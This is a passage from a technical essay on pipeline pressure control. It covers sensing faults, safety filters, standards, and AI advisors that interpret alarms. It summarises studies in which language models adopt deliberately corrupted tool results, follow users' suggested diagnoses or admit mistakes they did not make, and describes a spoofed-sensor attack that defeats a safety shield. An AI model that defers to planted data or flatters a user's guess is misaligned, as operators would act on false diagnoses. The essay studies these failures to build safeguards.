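| 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 28 |
| No test | Never | 45 after half an hour |

One minute is a reasonable choice. After a change in demand, the model's pressure moves about two-thirds of the way to its new value in 34 seconds, so a healthy loop has time to react within the minute.

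Choosing the limit on a real network would be harder. A manual section titled *Loop Break Alarm* gives a method for temperature controllers: set the output to maximum, time how long the reading takes to move by the required amount, and double that time. This would give a limit of about six seconds for the toy model. Engineers could not run this test on a low-pressure network with customers attached, because fully opening the valve would cause the accident. They would have to use smaller valve movements or a simulation. According to the same section, the alarm does not work during tuning, in manual operation or while the controller is stopped, which is when people tend to be working on the equipment.

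The response test is not much quicker than a plain high-pressure alarm. On the toy clock, an alarm on a live-mains gauge with a limit of 15 inches would sound after 2 minutes and 45 seconds. But the response test can run at the station using only the suspect reading, without another gauge or a telephone line.

A response test also catches faults unrelated to sensing lines. In January 2018, in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, someone investigating a customer's complaint found 2 pounds per square inch (psi) on a system meant for 14 inches of water column, or about 0.5 psi. The NTSB attributes this to debris on the seats of both the worker and monitor regulators. The sensing lines were presumably transmitting the correct pressure, but a response test would have detected the fault because the pressure would have stayed high after the valves moved to close.

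### Three causes of the same signal

A wide-open valve with low sensed pressure can mean that customers are using a great deal of gas, that a main has broken, or that the sensing line is no longer connected to the mains the valve feeds. From the regulator's side these look alike for the first minute or two. They need different responses, and the toy model shows where they part:

| | Demand at 1.8 times normal | Broken main, total outflow tripled | Disconnected sensing line |
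|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 73 percent open | Fully open | Fully open |
| Sensed pressure settles at | 11.4 inches | 7.7 inches | Zero |
| Pressure where customers are | 11.4 inches | 7.7 inches | Rises towards 69 inches |
| Effect of more gas | Restores the pressure | Feeds the leak | Overpressures the homes |

More gas helps only in the first case, when demand is high, and the utility can work out the maximum demand beforehand from past winters and the number of connected appliances. Above that maximum, opening the valve further is wrong whether the main has broken or the sensing line has become disconnected, so the controller can stop before the fault is identified. A single live gauge elsewhere on the network can then identify it, because the customers' pressure is low if the main has broken and high if the sensing line is disconnected.

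The ceiling could be too low. A cold spell worse than any on record, or a large new customer, would push real demand past it, and a controller that then stopped supplying gas would put out pilot lights in the coldest week of the year. Utilities would have to raise the ceiling as their networks grew, adding to the records they must keep current.

### Small test movements

A response test can reveal a wrong measurement only after trouble starts. The most demanding check, which can find the fault earlier, is to move the valve slightly on purpose and see whether the reading follows. In the toy model, raising the setpoint by 0.2 inches should raise the sensed pressure by about 0.19 inches within two minutes, a change customers would not notice. If the sensing line is on the wrong main, the pressure there does not respond.

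On a real network the response would be fainter. The Merrimack Valley had 14 stations, and when one let in a little more gas, the other 13 would close slightly and cancel much of the rise. Changes in demand also move the pressure by similar amounts all day. Staff would have to repeat the movement in a pattern and look for that pattern in the reading, which takes longer.

The usefulness of such a test also depends on when it is run. The old and new mains were still joined through the bypass until shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, so a nightly test at Winthrop Avenue would have passed every night of the project.

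The crew could have made the test part of the job by closing the bypass valves, then waiting and watching the gauge on the plastic main before cutting the pipe. They would probably have seen the pressure climb while the connection was still in place, and could have reopened the valves. The test takes perhaps ten minutes and needs no new equipment, but the crew would need a plan that includes the expected reading and what to do if they get a different one.

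Test movements are less attractive on an oil pipeline. A test is safe only if the system can withstand it when the worst explanation for the readings is true. The restarts at Marshall were in effect tests. At the rate oil was entering by 5:00 a.m., even a test stopped after the shift lead's estimate of 20 minutes would have sent about 130,000 gallons into a broken pipe.

### Learned anomaly detectors and virtual sensors

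Trained software can do some of these checks. A virtual sensor estimates a quantity from other readings, either because no gauge measures it or to check the gauge that does. An anomaly detector trained on past data raises an alarm when new readings depart from the usual pattern. Neither needs an engineer to model the hydraulics, which makes them attractive to utilities whose network models are out of date.

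The predictor that Xu and colleagues added to their simulated building was a virtual sensor, and the hotel forecaster's running error is a simple anomaly signal. Both were designed for buildings, where the faults were short or obvious, so their results are weak evidence about a gauge that drifts permanently while its readings remain plausible.

A virtual sensor with badly chosen inputs can be worse than none. Before the accident, the pressures in the cast-iron and plastic mains were practically equal. Software trained to estimate the plastic main's pressure could have learned to copy the gauges on the cast-iron main and been almost perfectly accurate. After the separation, it would have estimated a falling pressure in the plastic main and flagged the true, rising reading as an anomaly. The map test for independent gauges applies here too. No single disconnection should be able to cut off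 two of a virtual sensor's inputs, or an input and the gauge the sensor checks.

Retraining adds a slower version of the same problem. If a detector learns from last month's data and a gauge has been on the wrong pipe for two months, the detector will treat the wrong readings as normal and raise an alarm when somebody corrects the mistake. Utilities can reduce this risk by training only on data from periods when staff have physically verified the gauges, and by keeping an unchanged copy of the old detector to compare with the new one before replacing it. Physical tracing is the cheapest check, and even the most advanced checks depend on it.

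Frequent checks can also produce many false alarms. SCADA systems can deliver a reading every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. The 5 percent threshold in the three-gauge example would produce about 288 false alarms a day if each check were independent. Raising the threshold to J = 29 would cut that to one a year. In the toy model, this would delay detection only from about 45 seconds to about 75, because the fault grows so quickly. The delay would be much longer for slow faults.

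Even one false alarm a year per detector adds up across a whole company. NiSource had 2,072 low-pressure regulator runs. The NTSB lists four overpressure events on NiSource's network in the 15 years before the Merrimack Valley accident. Counting that accident, there was one event every three years. If every run had a detector that gave one false alarm a year, staff would get about six false alarms a day, and more than 6,000 for every real event. The count of real events may be incomplete, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds before false alarms no longer far outnumbered real events.

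A developer who reports only that a detector finds 99 percent of faults has left out how often it raises false alarms, which affects whether people believe it. Enbridge's leak alarms were usually harmless, so staff assumed the real one was too. Requiring two different kinds of evidence, such as a failed response test and a live gauge moving the other way, should reduce false alarms far more than tuning either one, as long as their false alarms don't share a cause.

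## Limiting what automation can do on a bad measurement

Checks on a measurement can miss a fault, so engineers also limit how much harm a controller can do before anyone notices. At Winthrop Avenue the monitor regulator was meant to provide this limit, but it measured pressure in the same abandoned main as the worker regulator.

### Two regulators and one main

The federal rule against a single incident disabling both devices, 49 CFR 192.199(g), gives only examples of physical damage. Cutting the bypass at Salem Street damaged nothing at the station, but it removed the one thing the regulators shared, their connection to the mains that customers were using.

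Reliability engineers quantify shared causes of failure with the beta factor, the fraction of one device's failures that would also disable the other. If each regulator fails once in every 100 times the network needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. With a beta factor of 5 percent, both fail about once in 1,700 times. For a fault like the one in Lawrence, the beta factor is 100 percent, so the second regulator adds no protection.

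The NTSB named inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing cause, although the station met the rule. It also found that Columbia Gas had considered only damage from digging as a risk to its sensing lines. The agency concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would have identified the error. In such an analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out how the rest of the system would respond. The method finds only failures that somebody lists, but NiSource's 2015 notice had already described this one.

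In a letter, the NTSB (2019) recommended that PHMSA require protection that "cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure". This is broader than the existing rule's examples because it explicitly covers mistakes. The NTSB also asked PHMSA to alert companies with low-pressure systems and recommend that they do a failure analysis.

### US rules in 2026

Seven years later, the recommendation is still not a binding rule. Congress ordered new rules in 2020, and PHMSA proposed them in *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023), which says that worker and monitor regulators alone are not enough to prevent an overpressure on some low-pressure systems. The proposal would require at least two methods of overpressure protection at new, replaced, relocated or otherwise changed stations serving these systems, according to Babst Calland's *PHMSA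 Releases Proposed Rule Addressing 2020 Pipes Act Gas Distribution Mandates* (2023).

PHMSA's advisory committee on gas pipelines considered the proposal in May 2026. *AGA Regulatory Update and the Impacts to the Contractor Community* (Seto, 2026), a presentation for the American Gas Association, listed changes PHMSA was considering. One would let companies use the same method of protection twice. Another would drop a separate duty to minimise the risk of overpressure when designing new stations, on the grounds that 192.199(g) already covers it.

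Both changes could weaken the remedy. Two devices of the same type can be independent if they sense different mains, but a rule that only requires two devices would also allow both to sense the same main. And the NTSB found that Winthrop Avenue had met 192.199(g). PHMSA also pointed to its planned changes to companies' risk-management programmes, which may partly make up for this.

The proposals on construction work are more likely to prevent a repeat. A qualified person would have to monitor gas pressure during any project that could cause an overpressure, and the committee supported this as written, according to *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026). Companies would also have to keep records of where their sensing lines run. According to PHMSA, Columbia Gas installed a new sensing line at Winthrop Avenue around September 2015 and never updated its records.

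Another proposal would require a formal review of changes that affect pressure control, including new overpressure technology. PHMSA was considering an exemption for work that poses no "known" risk of overpressure. The people who approved the plan at South Union Street did not recognise the risk, so they might well have claimed that exemption.

Cost explains much of the resistance. PHMSA estimated that 6,119 stations lacked a second level of protection and that adding it would cost $7,500 per station, or about $46 million. Gas industry associations estimated 50,265 stations at an average of $176,000, or about $8.8 billion. The associations represent the companies that would pay, but the gap in the station counts suggests that nobody has a reliable inventory.

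ITS (2026), a training company, reported that the committee passed all seven of its motions unanimously, five with conditions. It also reported an industry official's estimate that PHMSA would publish the final rule in the second quarter of 2027 and that the hardest provisions would take effect around January 2028.

### Separate sensing at Milpitas

At Pacific Gas and Electric's Milpitas Terminal in California, the backup valves did have their own sensors. On 9 September 2010, a crew was working on the terminal's backup electricity supply when power to some pressure transmitters became erratic. The transmitters sent falsely low readings, and the regulating valves opened fully, as the regulators in Lawrence did eight years later.

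The monitor valves, set to act at 386 pounds per square inch, worked by gas pressure and did not use the faulty transmitters. According to the NTSB's 2011 report, the pressure leaving the terminal peaked at about 396 pounds, just below the 400 that the company allowed on Line 132, one of the outgoing pipelines. The valves' separate sensing therefore kept the pressure within the official limit.

Line 132 ruptured anyway, about 39 miles away in San Bruno, at roughly 386 pounds. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The pipe there included short sections, installed in 1956, whose lengthwise seams were only partly welded. The company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, and the company had based the 400-pound limit on past operating pressure instead of a pressure test.

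Milpitas supports the case for independent sensing, but it also shows that limits, like readings, can be wrong. The monitor valves measured pressure in the right pipe, but the limit they enforced didn't reflect the pipe's actual strength.

### Relief valves, shutoff valves and the cost of closing

If a relief valve like the one in Centralia is mounted directly on a live main, it needs no sensing line and responds to the customers' pressure regardless of what the regulators do. It could also help when a crew connects the wrong pipes, as in Mansfield.

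The difficulty is giving the relief valve enough capacity. In the toy model, a fully open regulator passes 2.4 times normal demand. Holding the live mains at 24 inches of water column would require a relief valve that vents about as much gas as the whole neighbourhood normally burns. A valve with half that capacity would hold them at 38 inches, compared with 69 inches with no relief valve. The vented gas can ignite, so the outlet has to be well away from buildings and people.

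An automatic shutoff valve, or slam-shut, closes without venting gas when the pressure crosses a limit, and it stays closed until a technician resets it. A valve that trips only on high pressure never trips if it senses the abandoned main. Some designs also trip on low pressure. In the toy model, such a valve with a low limit of 6 inches would close after 12 minutes, when the live mains had reached about 29 inches. On a very cold evening, the same setting could turn a shortage of gas into a complete outage.

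Closing a gas supply creates hazards of its own, even though engineers often describe a valve that closes on a fault as "failing safe". Pilot lights go out when the pressure drops. If the gas then returns, any appliance without a working flame-safety device can release it unburned into a room. Technicians therefore have to shut off each meter before restoring the supply, then return to check and relight the appliances. Meanwhile, people may be without heating in winter and turn to improvised heaters.

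The Merrimack Valley accident gives an idea of the work involved. NiSource shut down the low-pressure system for 8,447 customers, and 27 other gas companies sent 586 service technicians, about one for every 14 customers. Restoring service to most customers took three months, but that is a poor guide to an ordinary outage because NiSource was also repairing fire damage.

Closing one station is much less disruptive than closing all of them. With 14 stations, the others might carry the load while a technician investigates. This advantage disappears if a utility installs the same learned controller at every station and the shared software causes them all to close on the same unusual day.

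### Limits on opening, speed and time

Less drastic limits keep the gas flowing but reduce the controller's authority. The simplest is a cap on how far the valve can open. In the toy model, a lower cap reduces the overpressure when the sensing line is on the wrong main, but it also leaves less gas for a cold evening:

| Maximum valve opening | True pressure after the sensing fault (inches) | Pressure on an evening with 1.8 times normal demand (inches) |
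|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 69 | 11.4 |
| 73 percent | 37 | 11.4 |
| 60 percent | 25 | 7.7 |
| 50 percent | 17 | 5.3 |

In this example the valve never needs to open more than 73 percent, so a cap at that level doesn't interfere with normal operation. But the cap is still loose, because if the fault happened on a summer night with half the normal demand, the true pressure would settle at about 147 inches, or 5.3 pounds per square inch. A cap that varies with the season and the hour would be tighter, but would depend on a demand forecast.

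Limiting the valve's speed instead gives people more time to respond. If the valve can open by only one percentage point a minute, the live mains reach about 22 inches half an hour after the separation, compared with 45 without the limit. They pass 15 inches after 15 minutes instead of 2 minutes and 45 seconds, which might be long enough for a technician to arrive. The limit makes little difference at dinner time, when the pressure dips to about 11.1 inches instead of 11.84. But with the limit, a sudden jump to 1.8 times normal demand would pull the pressure down to about 6.5 inches.

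A utility could also put a time limit on unusual commands. The controller might be allowed to hold the valve more than 60 percent open for only five minutes unless a person or another gauge confirmed the need. In the toy model, this permission would expire when the live mains were at about 20 inches. The confirmation must not come from the suspect reading, or the controller would keep renewing its own permission.

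When the time expires, the valve needs a setting to move to. Its normal opening of 42 percent is an obvious choice and would gradually bring the mains back to 12 inches if demand stayed normal. If demand halved overnight, the same opening would raise the pressure to 48 inches, and at 1.8 times normal demand the pressure would fall below 4 inches. A fixed setting is therefore only a temporary fallback. A second regulator sensing a different live main would be better because it can adjust to changes in demand.

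The remaining option is to let a learned controller choose setpoints while a conventional regulator moves the valve, as in the Trane trials. If the software can only choose setpoints between 11 and 13 inches, even a very bad choice does little harm as long as the regulator is sensing the right main. The utility loses some of the benefit of learned control because the regulator still controls the second-to-second response. The limit on setpoints would not have helped in Lawrence, where the conventional regulator itself was acting on the wrong measurement.

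### Safety filters for learned controllers

Runtime assurance means pairing a controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. While the system runs, a monitor checks its state and switches control to the simpler controller if the state approaches a limit. The Darmstadt heating network worked this way, switching to rule-based control when temperatures went outside set limits.

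A safety filter acts on individual commands, blocking or altering any that would take the system out of its safe range. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. For a pressure limit of 14 inches in the toy model, the function is

h = 14 − P

where P is the true pressure in the live mains. The filter allows h to shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

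dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ (gamma) sets how quickly the pressure may approach the limit. With γ at 0.5 per minute, and the toy model's equation for how pressure responds to the valve, this becomes a limit on the valve opening u at normal demand:

u ≤ [√(P/12) + 0.35(14 − P)] / 2.4

The square root accounts for the gas customers are using, and the other term accounts for the room left below the limit. The filter permits an opening of at most 71 percent at 12 inches, 58 percent at 13 inches, and 45 percent at 14 inches, which is just enough to replace the gas customers use. If the learned controller commands a smaller opening, the filter does not change the command.

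Suppose the controller reads the abandoned main and signals the valve to open fully. If the filter reads a live main, the true pressure rises towards 14 inches and stops there, so the customers are safe even though the controller is still wrong.

If the filter also reads the abandoned main, it has the same fault as the monitor regulator. The sensed pressure S replaces P in the formula, so the mathematical guarantee applies only to S, which is not the pressure any customer receives. As S falls, the filter calculates that there is more room below the limit. At 11 inches it permits an opening of 84 percent, and below about 9.7 inches it permits any opening at all. In the toy model this delays full opening from 2 minutes and 20 seconds to a little over four and a half minutes, but the true pressure still rises toward 69 inches.

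Shielding applies a similar idea to controllers that choose from a list of actions, such as switching pumps on and off. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the plant, and software uses them to work out in advance which actions in each state could lead to a violation. The shield then blocks those actions during training, operation or both.

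For Salaorni's simulated water network, a shield could stop a second pump from starting when a tank was nearly full. But his attack falsely reported that the tank was nearly empty, so the shield would have allowed both pumps to run. The tank would overflow even if the shield's model of the pumps were perfect.

Even with good readings, a cautious filter blocks useful actions, and any filter needs a roughly correct model of demand. If the filter in the example assumes normal demand when real demand is half that, its allowance at 14 inches is too large and the pressure continues to rise. Frequent interventions by a filter are also worth investigating, because the learned controller may be acting on a bad measurement that staff haven't noticed because the filter keeps correcting the results.

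### Filters when sensors fail

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends these methods to imperfect measurements by adding a safety margin based on the largest error a measurement could contain. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle.

For a gas gauge accurate to within 0.2 inches, such a margin barely restricts the valve. The filter treats a reading of 13.8 inches as if it might be 14. For a disconnected gauge, the error in the toy model eventually reaches 69 inches, and a margin that large would keep the valve practically shut. Methods like this suit gauges with a known accuracy, but a gauge on the wrong pipe has no useful error bound.

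Clark, Li and Zhang (2020) addressed failed sensors more directly in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (CPS are cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled machinery). Engineers list the sets of sensors that might fail together. For each set, the software keeps an estimate of the system's state that doesn't use those sensors. It then looks for a command that is safe under all the estimates.

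If two gauges are on the abandoned main and one is on a live main, an estimate that ignores the first two shows high pressure, while one that ignores the third shows low pressure. When the only constraint is an upper limit on pressure, the filter can meet it under both estimates by restricting the valve, without identifying which gauge is wrong.

The method needs a correct list of possible failures. If the engineers assume that only one gauge can fail at a time, every estimate will include at least one reading from the abandoned main. They have to list both gauges on that main as a single possible failure, which requires the same network map as the independence check.

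Low pressure puts out pilot lights, but setting a lower pressure limit to prevent this makes the problem harder. One estimate may then require more gas and another less, and no command can satisfy both. The method can sometimes resolve the conflict by comparing the estimates with one that leaves out more sensors, but this requires enough good gauges. Otherwise the utility has to decide in advance which error is worse. With a 75-pound supply on the other side of the valve, it is probably better to restrict the flow for a few minutes while someone checks a gauge.

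### Guidance and standards

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

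The guidance covers trained models in local controllers as well as those that analyse SCADA data. It describes language models as more typical of business networks, which are further from the valves. Of the risks it lists, model drift is closest to the fault in Lawrence. CISA notes that models can become less accurate when their input differs from their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect them. But drift usually means that a model no longer suits its data. In Lawrence, even a suitable model would have received pressure readings from the wrong main, so a company that only watched for drift could miss the cause.

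IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, is more specific about independence. It applies to instrumented safety functions, such as a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that together shut down a process. Designers have to assess whether a common cause could disable both the control system and the safety system. They generally cannot use the same device in both if its failure would create the danger and disable the response.

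The standard also limits how much risk reduction designers can claim from ordinary control equipment. A control layer outside the safety system can count for at most a tenfold reduction. If a learned controller were used in that layer, good test results alone would not justify removing a relief valve.

Even so, an assessor could apply IEC 61511 too narrowly by only comparing lists of devices. That assessor would have found the two regulators at Winthrop Avenue separate, and might have missed that both measured pressure in the same pipe, because a list of safety equipment may not include the pipe.

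Existing safety standards were written mainly for equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify and verify in detail, which is difficult with trained software. ISO and IEC addressed this problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far existing methods can establish that it is safe. Technical reports do not set requirements, but the two organisations have been developing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that does.

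One of the measures in TR 5469 is a supervision function, in effect a safety filter, that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. It lets a utility use a learned controller without proving every response correct, as long as the supervision is dependable. To prove that it is dependable at a gas regulator station, the utility would have to check the location of the supervisor's pressure tap, and check it again whenever a crew abandoned a main.

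## AI advisors that interpret alarms for operators

A safety filter that limits what a controller does to a valve does not limit the effect of an explanation on operators. The leak-detection analysts in the Marshall accident had no authority over the pipeline, yet staff kept pumping because of what the analysts told them. An AI advisor could do much of the analysts' job.

### How "unreliable" became "false"

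On the 6:35 a.m. call before the second restart, the night analyst should have reported only that the leak-detection model was unreliable.

The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012) shows how the analyst came to call the alarm "false". The shift lead wanted to consult regional management first. The supervisor asked what the procedure said, and the shift lead looked it up. Staff had to shut down the line if the alarm was valid or if its analysis was unfinished after 10 minutes, but could resume normal operation if the alarm was false. The supervisor asked the analyst what he called it, and he replied, "just call it a false alarm". The shift lead then read out the procedure for false alarms, which did not require regional approval.

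The procedure had no option for an alarm that the software could not assess. The analyst had to choose between two labels, and everyone took "false" to mean that there was no leak. Finding that the software was unreliable did not establish whether there was a leak, so staff should have treated the analysis as unfinished and kept the line shut.

Everyone on the call knew there might be a leak. The supervisor said they could consider it a leak or try again. The shift lead said the missing oil had either packed into the line or gone "on the ground". But once the alarm had a label, the procedure no longer required anyone to find out where the oil had gone.

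### Who was supposed to check for a leak

Each person thought someone else was checking the pressure history. The control-room operator, who was also running three other pipelines, told investigators that he had not reviewed it. He expected the shift leads and the analyst to do it. The analyst told them that examining the pressures for a leak was the operator's job. One shift lead looked at the history, but only back to the 4:00 a.m. restart, so he missed the sudden drop ten hours earlier. The supervisor relied on the analyst.

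The NTSB compared this with two transport accidents in which the person in charge deferred to a subordinate who seemed to know more. In Detroit in 1990, an airline captain just back from a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate on the ground in poor visibility. The first officer unknowingly directed them onto an active runway, where a departing aircraft hit theirs. In Alaska in 2007, a ship's officer on his first watch aboard left the navigation to a helmsman who had been on the vessel for 17 months, and the helmsman steered it onto rocks.

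Operators might show the same deference to an AI advisor that answers quickly and can quote the manuals. The NTSB also found that the on-call supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst, and that Enbridge did not regularly test its analysts' proficiency after they qualified. A utility that tested an AI advisor only before installing it would make a similar mistake.

### What AI advisors can do in a control room

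Researchers have built AI advisors for several parts of this work. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) describes exploratory uses of language models to suggest troubleshooting steps, draft maintenance plans and answer engineers' questions. FaultExplainer (2025) explains alarms on a simulated chemical plant. Other systems coordinate several diagnostic programs or combine maintenance records with knowledge of past failures. These research projects are not evidence that control rooms rely on AI advisors.

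The Marshall records suggest that software would have helped by retrieving information, even without diagnosing anything. According to the NTSB, operators on both shifts accepted column separation as the explanation for the alarms without first checking the elevation profile, the pressure and flow history, or the alarm log. All three contained evidence against column separation.

An AI advisor that retrieves procedures for operators can retrieve the wrong one. At Marshall, a search tool might well have ranked the draft procedure for "known" column separation above the approved 10-minute rule, because the draft's wording was closer to what staff believed they were doing. Such a tool should search only approved documents and show the conditions under which each procedure applies.

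Software that ranks alarms by urgency could also have helped, since Enbridge's SCADA system used the same sound for every alarm. But if developers trained the software on how staff had handled past alarms, it would probably learn to rank leak alarms low, because most of those had turned out to be harmless. In guidance quoted by the NTSB, the American Petroleum Institute advised companies to use the causes of past alarms as a guide but evaluate every alarm individually.

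### Language models that receive a second opinion

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, put language models in a position much like the analyst's. The experiment used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare diagnostic methods. There were 25 normal runs and 25 for each of five faults. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and had to classify each run as normal or as one of the five faults. They then diagnosed each run again with help from a classifier, a simple statistical program trained on other runs of the same plant.

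Kim also varied the instructions. In the table, a "missed correction" means the classifier was right but the model kept its wrong answer. A "lost answer" means the model was right on its own but changed to a wrong answer when the classifier was wrong.

| What the models received | Correct diagnoses | Missed corrections, out of 295 | Lost answers, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data only | 64.7 percent | Not applicable | Not applicable |
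| Plant data and the classifier's diagnosis | 77.4 percent | 140 | 15 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1 percent | 161 | 6 |
| The same, with the model's own earlier diagnosis added | 72.2 percent | 215 | 0 |
| No language model, classifier alone | 83.3 percent | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The classifier made the language models more accurate, but they were still 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone (95 percent interval 0.7 to 12). A plant that put one of these models between its diagnostic software and its staff could therefore end up with worse diagnoses. A developer who compared the model only with its own unaided performance would miss this and report a large improvement.

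The two sources could have complemented each other, since at least one was right in 92.8 percent of cases, but most models were poor at choosing between them. The models also failed in different ways, and two from the same company would need opposite safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but gave up 9 of 12 correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but rejected all 15 corrections. Its accuracy matched the classifier's, at 125 out of 150, and accepting those corrections would have raised its score to 140.

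Telling the models not to defer automatically to either source made them less likely to change their diagnoses, but no more accurate. Reminding them of their earlier diagnosis made them even less likely to change it. Kim could not tell whether this came from anchoring on the diagnosis or from its position in the prompt. Either way, a utility that reruns an advisor during an incident should consider giving it the readings without its previous diagnosis. At Marshall, an operator new to the shift went back through the data and found the pressure drop.

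These results come from one simulated plant, and the test did not include OpenAI's newest flagship model. Kim also chose a classifier that disagreed with the models often enough to make the comparison informative. The prompts described the classifier's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have encouraged the models to discount it. The models had to choose one of six conditions, so they could not answer that the data were insufficient. The analyst at Marshall similarly had to choose between "valid" and "false".

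In a test with four of the seven models, higher reasoning effort raised accuracy by 5.2 points without the classifier's help but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

### A language model with authority to act

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) reported much better diagnoses on the same simulated plant. Besides advising, the language model could respond to an alarm by changing setpoints within limits or switching on protective controls that engineers had already built. Separate software checked each proposed action, partly by simulating its effects. Alhazmi works at SABIC, a chemical company with an obvious interest in such systems.

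Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 test episodes, compared with 24 for the basic controls alone. It named the correct cause in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in an emergency shutdown.

The scoring was generous, however, because it counted a diagnosis as correct if the model named the right cause at any point in the episode. A model that is right 65 percent of the time would be right at least once in four independent attempts about 98 percent of the time. Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the actual boost to the score is smaller, but a control-room operator would hear all four answers and have to decide which to believe.

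Keeping the plant safe in these tests also didn't require a correct diagnosis. A fixed table of rules kept it within the limits equally well, although it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 episodes. Expert-designed controls also succeeded in all 39. The language model's advantage was therefore in explaining the problem, which matters if someone has to repair it afterwards.

Safety checks on an AI's actions can fail to prevent a shutdown when the AI has misdiagnosed the problem. In one run with less reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a change in the composition of the raw materials for a sticking valve. Each of its corrections passed the safety checks, but the plant still shut down. With more reasoning effort, the same model found the right cause and kept the plant running. This comparison used only one run at each setting, so it does not establish how much reasoning effort matters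 in general.

The model's performance also depended on the information in its summary. It managed all three scenarios in which the plant had to change to a new grade of product once the summary showed how far the plant was from its target. An AI advisor at Marshall that received data only from the 4:00 a.m. restart onwards would have missed the same earlier data as the shift lead.

Alhazmi used only the disturbances built into the simulator, so the results don't show how a model would handle a gauge on the wrong pipe. Alhazmi tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not Claude Opus 5.5 or the other newer models in Kim's study. Neither study included a human operator, so they measure the quality of a model's diagnoses and actions but not what staff would do with its advice.

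### Faulty tools and suggested explanations

An AI advisor usually depends on other software for its data, as the analysts did. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests of 14 language models with three tools: a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model. The researchers altered the tools' results to make them plausible but wrong. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68 percent of the time with web search. They often did so even when they could answer correctly without the tool.

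In some cases a model questioned the tool's result in its written reasoning, or stated the right answer, but still used the wrong one. Recording a model's doubts therefore gives little protection unless those doubts trigger some action. Prompting the models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

These models relied on their tools too much, whereas most of Kim's relied on the classifier too little. The tasks and prompts were different, and Kim's experiments do not explain why a model relies too much or too little on such sources. A model that resists bad data in one setting may not do so in another, so a utility has to test the advisor with its own tools and wording. In Kim's tests on vibrating machinery, most models were less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice when the data included the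 frequencies that each fault should produce. Regrouping the chemical plant's data by subsystem did not help in this way.

Wrong advice can also come from the person asking. Kim cites research from 2023 in which language models adopted users' stated preferences and sometimes admitted to mistakes they had not made, and a 2025 study in which models could favour a user's claim over conflicting evidence from a database. Kim's own experiment used models newer than both studies. In its test on data from a real semiconductor-etching machine, wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 initially correct diagnoses, while repeating the question overturned none.

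Control-room staff often suggest an explanation when they ask for help. In the first call about the alarm at 4:12 a.m., the operator and the night analyst agreed on column separation almost immediately. The analyst noticed only afterwards that the leak-detection model was set up wrongly for the closed valves at Niles. A user who types "we have column separation on startup, is this alarm false?" is likewise suggesting a diagnosis to an AI advisor. Developers could test whether such suggestions sway the advisor by asking about the same readings three times, with no suggested cause, with column separation and with a leak. If the diagnosis follows the suggestion, the advisor is adding little to what the user already believed.

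### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. Disuse is the opposite mistake of ignoring correct automated advice. Reducing one can easily increase the other, as it did when Kim told the language models to be more independent.

Experiments with people show both problems. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose measures Kim borrowed, counted separately how often people accept correct AI advice after a wrong first answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. A single rate of staff agreement with an advisor does not distinguish between the two. According to Kim's summary, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of many experiments and found that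 people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. These experiments were not about pipeline alarms, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

Both mistakes happened at Marshall. Staff ignored correct alarms from the leak-detection model and trusted the analyst's incorrect explanation. The NTSB concluded that they gave his interpretation more weight than reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure. His advice included a cause and a remedy, which may have made it more persuasive than an alarm that gave neither. Bansal's finding suggests that an AI advisor's fluent explanation could have the same effect.

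An AI advisor could still help here. Staff had learned to distrust leak alarms because so many were harmless, and diagnosing the harmless ones better could restore some of that trust. But this would work only if the advisor rarely dismissed a real leak, and ruptures are so uncommon that a utility could run it for years without learning whether it met that condition. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulated ruptures. These should include ruptures during shutdowns and startups, when harmless alarms are most common.

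### What useful advice should contain

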